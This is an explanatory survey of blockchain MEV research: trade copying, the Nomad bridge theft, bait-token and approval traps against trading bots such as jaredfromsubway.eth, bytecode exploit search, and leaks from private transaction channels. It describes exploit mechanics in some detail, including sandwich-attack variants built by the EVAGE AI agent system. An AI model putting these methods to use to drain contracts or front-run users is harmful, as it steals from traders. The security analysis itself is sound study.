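| Ethereum | Address replacement | 43,979 | $13.87 million | $315 |
| Ethereum | APE | 26,127 | $135.08 million | $5,170 |
| BSC | Address replacement | 516,128 | $13.25 million | $26 |
| BSC | APE | 52,799 | $29.45 million | $558 |

The two methods together could have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BSC. About 90% of the Ethereum profit would have come from transactions that address replacement could not copy, so the traders' contracts had blocked the simpler attack, whether by design or by accident.

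These sums are simulated, and a real copier would have earned less. The simulation assumes that the copier is a miner who can always place its own transaction ahead of the original, as though it had mined every block that year, and who has access to transactions that traders had sent to miners privately. A copier without these advantages would have had to outbid the original trader and any other copiers, and much of the profit would have gone to miners in fees. The simulation also assumes that traders do not know about APE and so do not redesign their contracts to resist it.

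Most of the simulated profit came from copying exploits, in which someone uses a flaw in a contract to take its funds, rather than from copying ordinary trading bots. The 100 most profitable copies account for 84 per cent of APE's profit on Ethereum, and the researchers examined each of them by hand. These copies made $113.43 million, of which $73.74 million came from 29 copies of known exploits and only $8.66 million from 55 arbitrages and liquidations. Most of the rest came from contracts with flaws that nobody had publicly reported.

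One such flaw accounted for $28.58 million. A contract that held users' deposits let any caller choose which account received them, so a copier could have waited for a legitimate collection and redirected the money to itself. By the time the researchers found the flaw, the contract no longer held funds at risk. They tried to warn the operators of this and other flawed contracts through a messaging service for blockchain addresses, but could not identify any of them.

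The replay included 35 known exploits that APE could have copied, 13 on Ethereum and 22 on BSC. Those on BSC were worth a further $22.39 million in simulated profit. The year's total therefore mainly measures how much an ideally placed copier could have taken from thieves or badly protected contracts, and is weak evidence of how much ordinary arbitrage bots stood to lose by trading in public.

### New bots after the 2017 post

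It is harder to show that people rebuilt strategies from past trades, because the chain does not record where a bot's operator got the idea. Daian and colleagues report one suggestive episode. In August 2017, two years before their study, they published a blog post about arbitrage on decentralised exchanges and the design of bots that could profit from it. They had run a bot of their own on an exchange called Etherdelta, where they observed 45 opportunities a day. From its results they calculated an expected profit of

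45 × (0.583 × 0.32 − 0.417 × 0.004) = 8.32 ETH a day.

The bot captured 58.3 per cent of the opportunities it tried. Each capture brought in 0.32 ETH, and a failed attempt cost 0.004 ETH. The expected profit was worth about $2,500 a day at the time.

Other bots soon outcompeted the researchers' bot. The researchers later found that most of the ten most profitable addresses in their data had begun trading shortly after the post. They write that its release "inadvertently sparked a thriving cottage bot economy".

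The timing fits that account, but the market for such trades was just forming in late 2017, and new bots would probably have arrived without the post. The researchers had no similar market that the post did not reach to use as a comparison. Their ranking also covers only some exchanges, and an apparent newcomer may have been an established operator using a new address.

Even if the post attracted the new bots, their operators may never have studied anyone's past trades. They could have learned from the post that arbitrage was profitable and how to build a bot for it. The post's estimate of the profit available to all bots, $4,472.75 a day, came from Etherdelta's list of open offers, which the exchange kept outside the blockchain.

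GasToken, the same group's tool for storing cheap gas, offers clearer evidence that bot operators copied what researchers published. After its release, the amount of gas that bots paid for per trade fell sharply. The tool had not existed before, so the operators who used it must have got the idea from the release. But they were again adopting published work and did not need to decode a rival's transactions.

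### Automated strategy building with EVAGE

Rebuilding a strategy used to require an experienced programmer. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that rebuilds strategies by writing trading bots. The agents use GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI.

EVAGE learned its basic strategies from research papers. It could also draw on existing code, the exchanges' technical documentation and more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of three networks: Ethereum, BSC and Base. The blocks supplied opportunities for testing the bots. The researchers did not ask EVAGE to infer a rival bot's strategy from its trades, so their results show only part of what rebuilding a bot from the public record would require. They mention another system, TxRay, that comes closer to this because it uses the transactions of a past exploit to produce a working reconstruction. However,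 TxRay is meant for investigating attacks and does not build trading bots.

One agent in EVAGE coordinates three others. The first writes code to find opportunities, the second writes code to plan the trades, and the third tests the result. If a test fails, the coordinator sends the error to the agent responsible. The finished bot does not use a language model, which would be too slow for live trading. The system accepts a bot only if it makes a profit when run on a copy of the ledger, so an agent cannot pass the test by inventing a result.

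EVAGE reproduced six published strategies, although human experts also reviewed the code. It then produced five variants. Each keeps a published strategy's sequence of trades but searches more widely for the best amount to trade. The search method came from one of the six strategies and was already in the code.

In one historical case, a user sold 369 WETH to a pool for USDC, which pushed down the pool's price for ETH. The published strategy would have bought ETH with 238,026 USDC, for a profit of 9.80 WETH. The variant would have spent about 1.9 million USDC, for a profit of 71.32 WETH.

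The researchers tested each strategy on three types of exchange on Ethereum. The totals below are sums of their results. Two of the strategies use temporary liquidity. The bot adds tokens to a pool just before a user's trade, collects part of the trading fee and then withdraws the tokens.

| Published strategy | Revenue of original (ETH) | Revenue of variant (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade after one user | 4,814 | 39,650 | 8.2 |
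| Temporary liquidity for one user | 49,986 | 51,068 | 1.02 |
| Temporary liquidity for several users | 3,247 | 24,797 | 7.6 |
| Sandwich around several users | 912 | 14,560 | 16.0 |
| Sandwich with added liquidity | 906 | 2,183 | 2.4 |

Wen and colleagues give a proof that the wider search cannot reduce profit. If a bot spends an amount a, its profit is

Π(a) = F(a) − p·a − G(a),

where F(a) is what it receives, p is the market price of the token it spends and G(a) is the gas cost. Let B be the set of amounts that the original strategy considers and H the larger set available to the variant. Since H contains every amount in B, the highest profit in H must be at least as high as the highest in B.

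The proof covers the variant that trades after one user, and it assumes that the bot finds the best amount in H. In practice, the variants use a ternary search instead of checking every amount. The search compares the profit at two amounts, discards a third of the range and repeats, so it can miss the best amount if profit has several peaks or levels off.

In four of the fifteen combinations of strategy and exchange type, the variant earned less than the original. On constant-product exchanges, for example, revenue from providing temporary liquidity to several users fell from 761 to 496 ETH, even though both versions started with the same 658,553 potential opportunities. The researchers attribute the fall to a search that stopped too early.

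Other comparisons began with different numbers of opportunities. On constant-product exchanges, the original strategy for providing temporary liquidity to one user started with 4.7 million, and its variant with 27 million. Some of the difference in revenue may therefore come from this gap rather than from better choices about how much to trade.

These figures are also upper bounds, because the tests gave the bots unlimited capital and no competitors, and assumed that they could see users' trades in advance and place their own around them. The researchers compared EVAGE with the published strategies and with a single-agent version. On 10,000 BSC blocks, EVAGE made 31.17 BNB (the network's currency), and the single-agent version made 3.81 BNB. The researchers did not compare EVAGE with professional searchers' bots, so the results do not show that a newcomer could take business from those searchers.

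There is better evidence that EVAGE makes bots cheaper to build. It adapted strategies to other types of exchange and to the other two networks, with reported language-model costs of less than $60. It moved six strategies to BSC, taking at most 2.4 hours for each. Wen and colleagues say they are restricting access to the parts of the code that someone could use directly in live trading.

### Mass copying in the Nomad theft

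In August 2022 many people attacked Nomad, a bridge between blockchains, by copying an exploit that had already succeeded. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the bridge locked a user's tokens on one network and issued an equivalent amount on another. In June 2022 its operator had introduced a poorly tested update with a serious flaw, and hackers began to exploit it on 1 August.

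Because of the flaw, the contract did not check whether anyone had approved a withdrawal. *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, by the security company Halborn, quotes a developer who explained that anyone could copy the data from the first hacker's transaction, replace the address and send it again. Bots replace addresses in the same way when they copy pending trades, but here the method worked on finished transactions. Each withdrawal left the flaw open and most of the money still in the bridge, so anyone who read the public record could find a transaction to copy that would still work.

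People with no special skills joined in. The Record's *'Frenzied mob' steals more than $156 million from crypto platform Nomad* quotes a post about "random people" in public chat groups who had each taken between $3,000 and $20,000. Many wallets withdrew exactly $202,440 in USDC.

It is not clear how many people took part. One early report, Blockworks' *Nomad Token Bridge Raided for $190M in ‘Frenzied Free-For-All’*, put the number of addresses at about 41. Halborn describes "a swarm of copycats". Even an exact count of addresses would not show how many people were behind them.

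The FTC puts the amount stolen at $186 million. It alleges that Nomad could not respond in time because it lacked adequate procedures for handling security incidents. The withdrawals continued even though anyone could see them as they happened.

Nomad then tried to persuade people to return the money. Blockworks reports that Nomad offered to consider a bounty of up to 10 per cent for anyone who returned at least 90 per cent of what they had taken. People posing as the company published their own addresses to intercept the payments. According to OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist*, Nomad soon announced that it had received more than $32 million from 86 addresses and thanked the "white hats", people who exploit a flaw to protect the funds. Some of those who returned money may have planned to from the start, while others may have changed their minds or wanted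 the bounty, but their withdrawals look the same on the chain.

The Record's *FTC orders crypto platform Nomad to distribute $37.5 million after 2022 theft* gives a later figure, from a settlement that the FTC proposed in December 2025. Nomad may have recovered more than $37.5 million, because the order covers only money that Nomad had not already returned to customers. The FTC says that consumers lost about $100 million.

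### Copying as defence

White hats can also use an imitation attack to stop a theft. A validator that sees an exploit in a pending transaction can copy the exploit, execute its own version first and return the money to the intended victim. Qin and colleagues propose that miners do this automatically. In their tests, APE was fast enough to do this, and the 35 exploits it could have copied yielded about $96 million in simulated profit.

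The additional benefit would have been smaller than that, because APE would have copied rescues as well as thefts. Of the 29 exploit transactions among the 100 most profitable copies on Ethereum, 12 came from people who said they were white hats.

White hats also need protection from copiers. In 10 of those 12 cases, the sender appears to have submitted the transaction to miners privately. Qin and colleagues suggest that the senders wanted faster inclusion or feared that someone would imitate them. An attacker can hide an exploit the same way, and a defender who watches only the public mempool would then see it too late.

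APE would also need a separate way to recognise theft. It looks for profit without examining a transaction's purpose, so a validator using it without such a check would also take money from legitimate arbitrage bots. The validator would then have to be willing to hand over what it had seized. Qin and colleagues suggest a bounty could encourage this, but leave the details to future work.

### Copying as competition

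Copying can also reduce the profits of established bots by making it easier for others to compete. Wen and colleagues argue that a few experienced teams dominate the business because bots are hard to build, and that EVAGE would let smaller operators enter.

The early arbitrage market is only weak evidence that new entrants drive profits down. Daian and colleagues found that bots' total revenue fell from 10–100 ETH a day in the busy period after late 2017 to 1–10 ETH a day later. More bots were competing by then, but Daian and colleagues link the smaller average opportunity to smaller trades by users and better-designed exchanges. Single bots still dominated the market for long periods, even though anyone could look up their trades. Some leading bots left after their operators failed to update their strategies.

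Whether users would gain from more competition depends on the kind of trade. More arbitrage bots could bring prices on different exchanges together sooner. But two of EVAGE's five variants are sandwich attacks, and cheaper tools for those attacks could lead to more victims.

Searchers also have less reason to spend money looking for opportunities if copiers take most of the profit. Operators can respond by hiding their transactions or by submitting decoys, since a bot that copies any transaction that looks profitable will also copy one written to deceive it.

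## Traps set for bots whose behaviour is visible

An adversary setting a decoy for a particular bot needs to know what that bot will trade, and much of this is recorded on the blockchain. A busy bot leaves thousands of examples of the price gaps it acted on, the sums it committed and the unfamiliar contracts it interacted with.

*How a MEV bot hunts without a mempool*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes an arbitrage bot on Arbitrum whose operator had not published its code. The writer used only public data: the patterns in the bot's transactions, how often they failed, and traces of what its contracts did. The writer found eight versions of the bot, released over two months, through the operator's deployment history. Later posts in the series cover how the bot sizes its trades.

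An adversary can also test a guess about a bot by staging a small opportunity and watching whether the bot takes it. The bot's response goes on the chain, and the adversary loses only a little money by letting it win.

### Bait tokens

A token on Ethereum is a smart contract, so its author decides what happens when someone trades it. A bait token looks like an ordinary token in a profitable trade, but runs hidden instructions when a bot makes the trade. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) identified 104 attacks on trading bots between July 2021 and April 2025, of which 101 used bait tokens and three used fake pools. The earliest cost its victim 30 ETH, then worth about $76,000. The largest took 250 ETH, and losses totalled about $2.76 million.

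All 104 attacks exploited the same weak access check. A bot's contract holds tokens and should move them only on its operator's instructions. The contract can check which account started the transaction, or which account or contract is calling it. The victims' contracts checked only which account had started the transaction. When the operator's software sent a transaction to buy the bait token, the token's code called the bot's contract and made it transfer its funds to the attacker. The check passed because the operator's account had started the transaction.

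The bait tokens stored instructions prepared for particular operators' accounts and ran them when one of those accounts started a trade. The attackers must have chosen their targets in advance and worked out which instructions each bot's contract would accept. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, another post on the Flashbots forum, compares the method to phishing, in which the victim clicks the malicious link.

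Operators can protect themselves by refusing tokens that don't follow the usual standard. In a newer variant, an attacker used standard tokens and hid the trap in a refund. A service called BackRunMe passes trading opportunities to searchers, who must refund part of their profit to an address chosen by whoever supplied the opportunity. The attacker chose the address of a contract that called the bot as soon as the refund arrived.

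Sandwich bots have also lost money without any bait. Under the old mining system, the network sometimes discarded a block in favour of a competing one, which exposed the discarded block's transactions. Zellic's *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch* describes how a rival could then take only the first purchase from a bot's sandwich and place its own trades around it. One attacker made just 0.4 ETH this way. Bots now guard against this by making their transactions fail in any block except the intended one.

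Yang and colleagues found the 104 attacks by searching 65.8 million transactions sent to known bots. They looked for transfers of a bot's tokens after a call from a contract the bot had never dealt with, which left 164,404 candidates. They kept only those that fit one malicious pattern, so they probably missed other kinds of attack, and checked the results by hand. Only three of the attacks had been publicly reported, although anyone could see all 104 on the chain.

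### The career of jaredfromsubway.eth

The best-known victim of a trap is jaredfromsubway.eth, a sandwich bot that a pseudonymous operator has run since early 2023. Okwatch's *Infamous ‘jaredfromsubway’ MEV Bot Resurfaces with New Attacks* reported a new version in August 2024. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* counts 6.4 million transactions across the two versions. The security company Blockaid estimates that the bot made 70 per cent of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but does not say over what period.

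Published figures for the bot's earnings measure different things. Value the Markets' *The Rise and Fall of JaredFromSubway* repeats estimates of $34–40 million in gross revenue and more than $6 million in net profit. If those estimates are right, more than four fifths of the revenue went to fees. Okwatch writes that the new version generated about 765 ETH from 85,000 transactions, but does not make clear whether this is before or after fees.

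The total value of a bot's trades is an even poorer guide to its earnings. In May 2026 the bot jaredfromsubway sandwiched a sale by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who had agreed to accept any price and received just under $5. According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026), the bot committed more than $1.14 million in WETH to this attack. Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin* reports that it gained nothing after gas fees.

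### The staged market of June 2026

On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from the bot after building a fake market for it to trade in. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* lists the losses as 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT, another token that tracks the dollar.

The trap relied on approvals. Before a contract can collect tokens from an account, the account must approve a maximum amount, and the approval lasts until the contract uses it or the owner cancels it. The attacker deployed fake wrappers, contracts that appeared to take in a real token and issue a substitute, and pools in which the substitutes seemed mispriced. To take the apparent arbitrage, the bot approved a wrapper to collect some of its WETH, traded the substitute through the pools and ended up with slightly more WETH than before. In one early trade it gained about 0.001 WETH (roughly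 $2), which the attacker had supplied.

According to BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), the wrappers at first collected the approved tokens. The attacker later added a switch that could make a wrapper, for a single block, leave the bot's tokens where they were but still pay the bot a small profit. The trade looked like a success, and the bot neither checked whether the wrapper had used the approval nor cancelled it, so the approval remained open.

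The attacker had to turn the switch on before the bot's trade executed. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* describes the attacker paying to get a transaction in ahead of the bot's, as the bot did to its victims. If the bot simulated the trade beforehand, the simulation would probably have shown the wrapper behaving normally, because the switch was still off.

The approvals grew from about 0.007 WETH to 92.16 WETH per contract. The attacker then used the approvals that were still open to collect the bot's tokens in a single transaction. The Block cites an analysis by a developer known as banteg, who found 16 open approvals of the larger size, enough to account for all the WETH stolen.

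BlockSec's block numbers imply that about 21 hours passed between the start of the set-up and the theft, and CertiK also describes a wait of nearly a day. The switch was in use for less than an hour of that time. The Block, however, reported that the attacker had deployed the fake tokens over several weeks.

The bot first traded the fake tokens one block after the set-up began. This suggests that the attacker already knew what would attract it, although a bot that trades almost any new token is easy to attract. The accounts of the theft do not establish how the attacker chose the design. The bot's past trades, its balances and each approval it granted were public, so an attacker could have used them to learn how it traded and to track how much could be stolen.

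The operator could see the same approvals but did not cancel them in time. Blockaid, which sells a tool for blocking malicious approvals, says it flagged the attacker's contracts before the theft. It argues that its tool would have stopped the bot's first dangerous approval, but it may have flagged the contracts only after that approval.

#### The claim of a $15 million loss

BlockSec traced $7.5 million in losses but puts the total at about $15 million, a figure it attributes to a claim by jaredfromsubway. The Block found that the claim came from an X account that had changed its username eight times and was probably run by an impersonator. No security firm had traced a loss above about $7.5 million.

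An on-chain message supports the lower figure. Protos reports that jaredfromsubway.eth's address sent the attacker a note that began "Well played" and asked for 2,150 ETH back within 48 hours. Sending the note required the address's private key, whereas anyone can use the bot's name on X. Protos calculates that the request was for about half of the stolen funds, which fits CertiK's total of 4,424 ETH.

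The operator threatened legal action if the attacker refused. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money. CertiK traced 3,000 ETH to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where funds came from, and found that the attacker had exchanged most of the rest for another dollar token. Blockaid, CertiK and Protos do not report whether the bot resumed trading.

### Unpublished code and public bytecode

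Many operators keep their source code private, but anyone can study the bytecode. Some contracts are harder to follow because they calculate where to jump in the program as they run. Among the ten most active bots that Yang and colleagues examined, six used so many of these jumps that a standard analysis tool could reach less than a tenth of their code.

The researchers built a tool called SKANF to get around this. Ethereum programs may jump only to places marked as valid destinations, so SKANF collects all these destinations and replaces each hidden jump with an explicit list of them. This made all the code reachable in five of the six bots.

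SKANF then searches for a way to make the contract transfer its tokens to an outsider. It uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make the program reach a chosen instruction. A complex contract has too many paths to explore them all, so SKANF starts from the inputs of the bot's past transactions. Finally, it tests any attack it finds on a private copy of the ledger.

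Yang and colleagues ran SKANF on 6,554 bots with unpublished source code. It flagged 1,046 as vulnerable and produced working attacks on 394. Without past transactions, it flagged only 738, so the public history exposed the other 308. Only 24 of those 308 led to working attacks, which suggests that the history was more useful for finding weaknesses than for exploiting them. Of the 394 attacks, 178 required undoing the hidden jumps.

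The researchers put the potential losses from these attacks at $10.6 million, but this assumes that a thief struck each contract when its balance peaked. On 5 June 2025, the attacks could have taken only about $566,000. Both figures cover just seven major tokens. In 141 of the 394 cases, an attacker would also have had to lure the operator into starting the transaction, as the bait tokens did.

The following comparison separates bots with hidden jumps from the rest, using subtraction from the researchers' totals:

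| Bots | Number analysed | Flagged as vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hidden jumps | 5,784 | 801 | 14% |
| With hidden jumps | 770 | 245 | 32% |

The higher rate does not prove that hiding the code made it less safe. Hidden jumps were more common among the busiest bots, which gave SKANF more past transactions to work from and may have had more complex contracts. The study also does not show that unpublished code is worse than published code, because every bot in the sample had unpublished code.

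Obfuscating their code could still hurt the operators, because it defeated the tools they might have used to check their own contracts. One attacker used a token called Destroyer Inu to take 22 ETH from a bot whose code had several layers of obfuscation. The researchers found that Mythril, an existing analysis tool, detected the weak access check but rated the risk as low because it missed the way to steal the funds.

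Operators also had a financial reason to choose the weak check, which looks only at who started the transaction. Yang and colleagues estimate that this check uses about 8 units of gas, while verifying the caller properly uses 449 when a bot trades with one common type of pool. At a gas price of 12 gwei, 10,000 proper checks would cost about 0.054 ETH. That is far less than the average loss of about $26,500 in the recorded attacks, but an operator pays for the checks on every trade and may never be attacked.

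### Theft as a form of discipline

Operators mostly learned from losses like these to protect their bots, rather than to do less harm to users. BlockSec advises operators to confirm that a contract has used each approval and to cancel any that remain. Following this advice makes a bot safer but doesn't stop its operator from using it to attack users.

The bait for jaredfromsubway.eth was a fake arbitrage, so it could also have caught a bot that only did arbitrage, which brings prices together, if that bot handled approvals the same way. A sandwich bot that cancelled its approvals would have escaped. An adversary could instead use an order that only a sandwich bot would want to trade around, as US prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of doing. But a thief has no reason to spare useful bots, and the loss depends on how much the bot holds, not on how much harm it has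 done.

A large theft might still reduce sandwich attacks by taking the money a bot trades with. But other bots could then make the same attacks, unless they lacked the capital or skill.

The attacker did not have to give any of the proceeds to the bot's past victims. Protos reports that people sent messages to the attacker's address, saying jaredfromsubway.eth had taken their money and asking for it back. One called the attacker "our Robin Hood in a White Hat".

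## The move to private transaction channels

A trader can hide a pending trade from rival bots by sending it straight to whoever is assembling the next block, although the finished trade is still public. SparkPool, a large group of miners, first offered this service on Ethereum in August 2020, according to Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum*. (PoW and PoS stand for proof of work and proof of stake, the systems that Ethereum used before and after it replaced miners with validators in September 2022.)

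Lyu and colleagues also found that some thieves sent their exploits privately to keep white hats from seeing them in time, and that this became more common after 2022.

### Flashbots bundles

Flashbots, which launched its service in January 2021, created a market for private transaction submission. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked under the mining system. A searcher found an opportunity, often by watching the public mempool, and put the transactions into a bundle, a list that a miner had to execute in the given order or leave out entirely. For a sandwich attack, the bundle contained the bot's purchase, the victim's trade and the bot's sale. Bundling them removed much of the risk that the bot would buy tokens and then fail to sell them as planned.

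The searcher added a payment for the miner and sent the bundle to a Flashbots server, which passed it to participating miners, who picked the bundles that paid them most. Rival searchers could not see the trade or the bid before the block was published, but Flashbots and all the participating miners could. A miner could have copied a profitable bundle and kept the proceeds. To deter cheating, Flashbots vetted miners before admitting them and permanently banned any that tampered with a bundle.

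Miners risked little by joining, since they only had to change their software and could ignore any bundle that did not pay. By March 2021, the miners using Flashbots had 61.7 per cent of Ethereum's computing power. Their share reached 97.6 per cent in May and about 99.9 per cent by February 2022. These estimates count all of a miner's power if it included even one bundle that month. Flashbots' own dashboard showed a lower figure, 74.5 per cent. The share of blocks containing a bundle peaked at 60.6 per cent in July 2021.

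Flashbots published every bundle after it reached the chain, so outsiders could see which transactions a searcher had submitted together. The chain does not record this grouping. Two competing services, Taichi and Eden, did not disclose which transactions had come through them.

Bots moved to private channels sooner than the traders they attacked. Weintraub and colleagues counted 99,928 sandwich attacks between November 2021 and March 2022. The attackers sent 81 per cent of them through Flashbots, 13 per cent through other private channels and 5.6 per cent through the public mempool. The bots could find their victims' trades because the victims were still broadcasting them to the public mempool.

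Some miners seem to have attacked users directly. The researchers found two accounts that together made 151 private sandwich attacks outside Flashbots. Each account's attacks appeared only in blocks from a single mining pool, so the researchers concluded that the two pools, Flexpool and F2Pool, were probably behind them.

### Searchers' profits under sealed bids

A searcher in a sealed auction cannot tell the lowest bid that would win, and Weintraub and colleagues argue that this led searchers to overpay. The researchers examined just over a million sandwich attacks from May 2020 to March 2022, nearly half through Flashbots. Searchers earned an average of 0.02 ETH per sandwich through Flashbots and 0.13 ETH outside it. Miners earned 0.125 ETH with Flashbots and 0.048 ETH without it.

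If these averages describe the two sides of the same attacks, their combined profit was 0.178 ETH outside Flashbots and 0.145 ETH through it, about 19 per cent less. The searcher's share was 73 per cent outside Flashbots and 14 per cent through it. On this reading, sealed bids mainly changed who got the money, and the victims were hardly better off.

The two groups of attacks differ in more than their use of Flashbots, so the gap in searchers' profits can't be attributed to Flashbots alone. The group outside Flashbots includes attacks made during the roughly nine months before the first Flashbots block, when fewer bots may have been competing. It also includes attacks sent through other private channels, where a searcher may have had a special arrangement with a miner.

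Searchers also paid nothing for a losing bundle, so they could try for small profits that would not have justified the risk of a failed transaction in the public mempool. Those extra attacks would lower the average profit through Flashbots even if every searcher earned more overall. In calculating profit, the researchers subtracted the costs of completed sandwiches but not the fees that bots paid for failed attempts. This omission makes the public mempool look more profitable than it was.

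Weintraub and colleagues conclude that most searchers had no good reason to keep making sandwich attacks through Flashbots. But a searcher that returned to the public mempool would have exposed its trades to rivals again and could not have counted on earning 0.13 ETH. Searchers were still using Flashbots for most of their attacks at the end of the period studied. Comparing the same bots before and after they joined, on victims' trades of similar size, would better show how much sealed bids cost them.

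### Who can read a private transaction

Now that builders assemble most blocks, a private transaction passes through more intermediaries than it did under mining. A user's wallet or trading application usually sends it to a submission service, which forwards it to one or more builders. Each builder then sends its finished block through a relay to the validator.

| Party | What it can read before the block is published |
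|---|---|
| Wallet or trading application | The whole transaction |
| Private submission service | The whole transaction |
| Searchers, if the service runs an auction | Some or all of the transaction |
| Builders that receive it | The whole transaction |
| Relay | The whole block |
| Validator | The bid and a fingerprint of the block, until it signs |

Validators therefore see less than miners did, while builders see more than anyone else. In *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (2025), Mizrach and Yoshida report that two builders produce nearly 80 per cent of blocks. A user who wants a private transaction to execute quickly has to trust at least one of these two builders with the transaction's contents.

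### Order-flow auctions

Arbitrage bots that trade directly after a user's trade do the user no harm, but hiding the trade hides it from them too. An order-flow auction sells the position directly after the trade, as the Polygon auctions do, and returns part of the payment to the user.

Searchers need to know something about the user's trade to bid sensibly. The auction rejects any bid that would put a transaction in front of the user's, but a searcher who has learned enough from the auction could send the two transactions of a sandwich attack by another route.

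In *No Place to Hide* (2026), Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues compare how four auctions on Ethereum try to prevent this. Flashbots' MEV-Share lets users choose which details to reveal. MEVBlocker mixes real trades with decoys and removes details such as the minimum amount the user will accept. Blink and Merkle, which merged in 2026, show the full transaction, but only to searchers they have approved.

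### Users who switched after an attack

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, examined what 36,205 users did after bots sandwiched one of their public trades. Within 60 days of the first attack, 13,473 of them (37.2 per cent) had begun submitting transactions privately. The rate rose with the number of attacks and passed 54 per cent after the seventh. Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as learning, since users who suffered more attacks had more chances to notice them and find a defence.

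The study followed only users whom bots had attacked, so it cannot show how many would have switched without being attacked. In the same data, the share of all Ethereum transactions sent through private channels rose from 31.8 per cent in November 2024 to 50.1 per cent in February 2025. Some victims may have switched because their wallet or trading application changed its default settings.

Active traders also have more opportunities both to suffer an attack and to use a private channel. Suppose each transaction has an independent 1 per cent chance of going through a private channel, whether or not a bot has attacked the user. The probability of using one at least once in n transactions is

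1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 37 per cent for a user who makes 46 transactions in 60 days and 54 per cent for one who makes 78. A difference in activity could therefore produce the same rise without any learning. Mancino and Rezzoli find that addresses attacked more often made more transactions in total.

Two of their other results also weaken learning as an explanation. Users who switched had lost almost the same amounts as those who did not. Many victims also kept trading the same day, which the authors take as a sign that most either hadn't noticed the attack or had accepted such losses as a cost of trading. Comparing victims with similarly active users whom no bot had attacked would help separate the effect of an attack from the general move to private channels.

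### Conflicting estimates of private use

Published estimates range from almost no private transactions to a large majority. Some of them measure different things.

| Source | Period | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | June 2021 to September 2022 | 2.45% private (monthly average) | All transactions |
| Lyu and colleagues | September 2022 to December 2023 | 7.86% private (monthly average) | All transactions |
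| Mizrach and Yoshida | 2024–25 | Just over 98% public | All transactions |
| Mancino and Rezzoli | February 2025 | 50.1% private | All transactions |
| Heimbach and colleagues | Mid-2023 | 60% public | Swaps |
| Heimbach and colleagues | Mid-2026 | Under 20% public | Swaps |

The measured share of private transactions depends heavily on whether all transactions are counted or only swaps. Sandwich bots target swaps on exchanges, so someone sending tokens to a friend has little to fear from them. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data for November and December 2024, about 34 per cent of all transactions were private, compared with 71 per cent of those labelled as ordinary swaps. The 71 per cent figure falls between the two from Heimbach and colleagues, who found that private channels carried a growing share of swaps from 2023 to 2026.

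The conflict between 98 per cent public and 50 per cent private is harder to resolve, because both figures cover all transactions and the dates are close. The most likely cause is the data. Mizrach and Yoshida used records from Blocknative, a company that monitored the mempool, and later from a group called ethPandaOps. Blocknative tracked each transaction until it was final, and Lyu and colleagues explain that it labelled a transaction private if its nodes first detected it in a finished block. Mizrach and Yoshida would have counted private transactions as public if they included every transaction in these records without checking whether it had ever been pending.

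Mancino and Rezzoli's estimate of the private share may instead be too high. They treated any transaction missing from Mempool Dumpster, a Flashbots archive of public transactions, as private. Heimbach and colleagues found gaps in the same archive, so they excluded periods with poor coverage and checked the rest against a second Flashbots collection. They say that outages led Mancino and Rezzoli to misclassify some victims' trades from late 2024 as private. Missing records could also account for part of the later jump in Mancino and Rezzoli's estimate, from 34.8 per cent in January 2025 to 50.1 per cent in February.

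In early 2022, bots made 81 per cent of sandwich attacks through Flashbots. By mid-2026, more than 80 per cent of swaps had no confirmed appearance in the public mempool, but that includes some from hours when the data were too poor to tell whether they had appeared there. These figures measure different things, and neither is the share of Ethereum's users who have chosen a private service.

### Attacks on private trades on Ethereum

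Private submission did not completely stop sandwich attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, with losses of about $409,000. A single address, which they link to jaredfromsubway.eth, made 65 per cent of them. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks in those months. If gaps in the archive made public trades look private, the busiest sandwich bot in the public mempool would also appear to be the main attacker of private trades.

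Heimbach and colleagues identified seven bots that specialised in sandwich attacks on private trades. The bots carried out 30,607 of these attacks in the three years to June 2026, making $622,358 before fees and $254,566 after. Similarities in the bots' code and in the history of the accounts that deployed them suggest that one operator controlled them all.

In the same period, 195 bots made nearly 1.8 million attacks on public trades. Private swaps came to outnumber public ones, so a user was far less likely to be attacked in a private channel. The researchers left out occasional attackers and trades whose status was unclear, so they probably undercounted private attacks. But the true count would have to be many times higher to reverse that comparison.

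The attackers also seem to have had less information than in the public mempool. In a typical attack on a public trade, the bot's two transactions came immediately before and after the victim's. In the private attacks, the median distance was 58 transactions from the bot's purchase to the victim's trade and 131 from the victim's trade to the bot's sale. About 92 per cent of the private attacks were profitable before fees, compared with 99 per cent in the public mempool.

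#### Leaks through auctions

No builder's blocks contained clearly more than their share of the attacks, although builders were obvious suspects because they can read every private transaction they receive. Heimbach and colleagues found 63 per cent of the victims' trades in data from at least one of the four order-flow auctions they examined.

Of the victims' trades that the researchers traced to an auction, 28 per cent were in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker. A searcher who followed both could learn more than either was designed to reveal. MEVBlocker shows the hash of each transaction but mixes in decoys. MEV-Share hides the transaction's hash by hashing it a second time. A searcher can apply the second hash to every entry from MEVBlocker and look for the result in MEV-Share. A match proves that the trade is real and lets the searcher combine the details from the two auctions.

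Blink accounted for 62 per cent of the traced trades. Its approved searchers could see the whole transaction, so they did not need to combine sources. A dishonest searcher might have been approved, or someone might have passed the information on.

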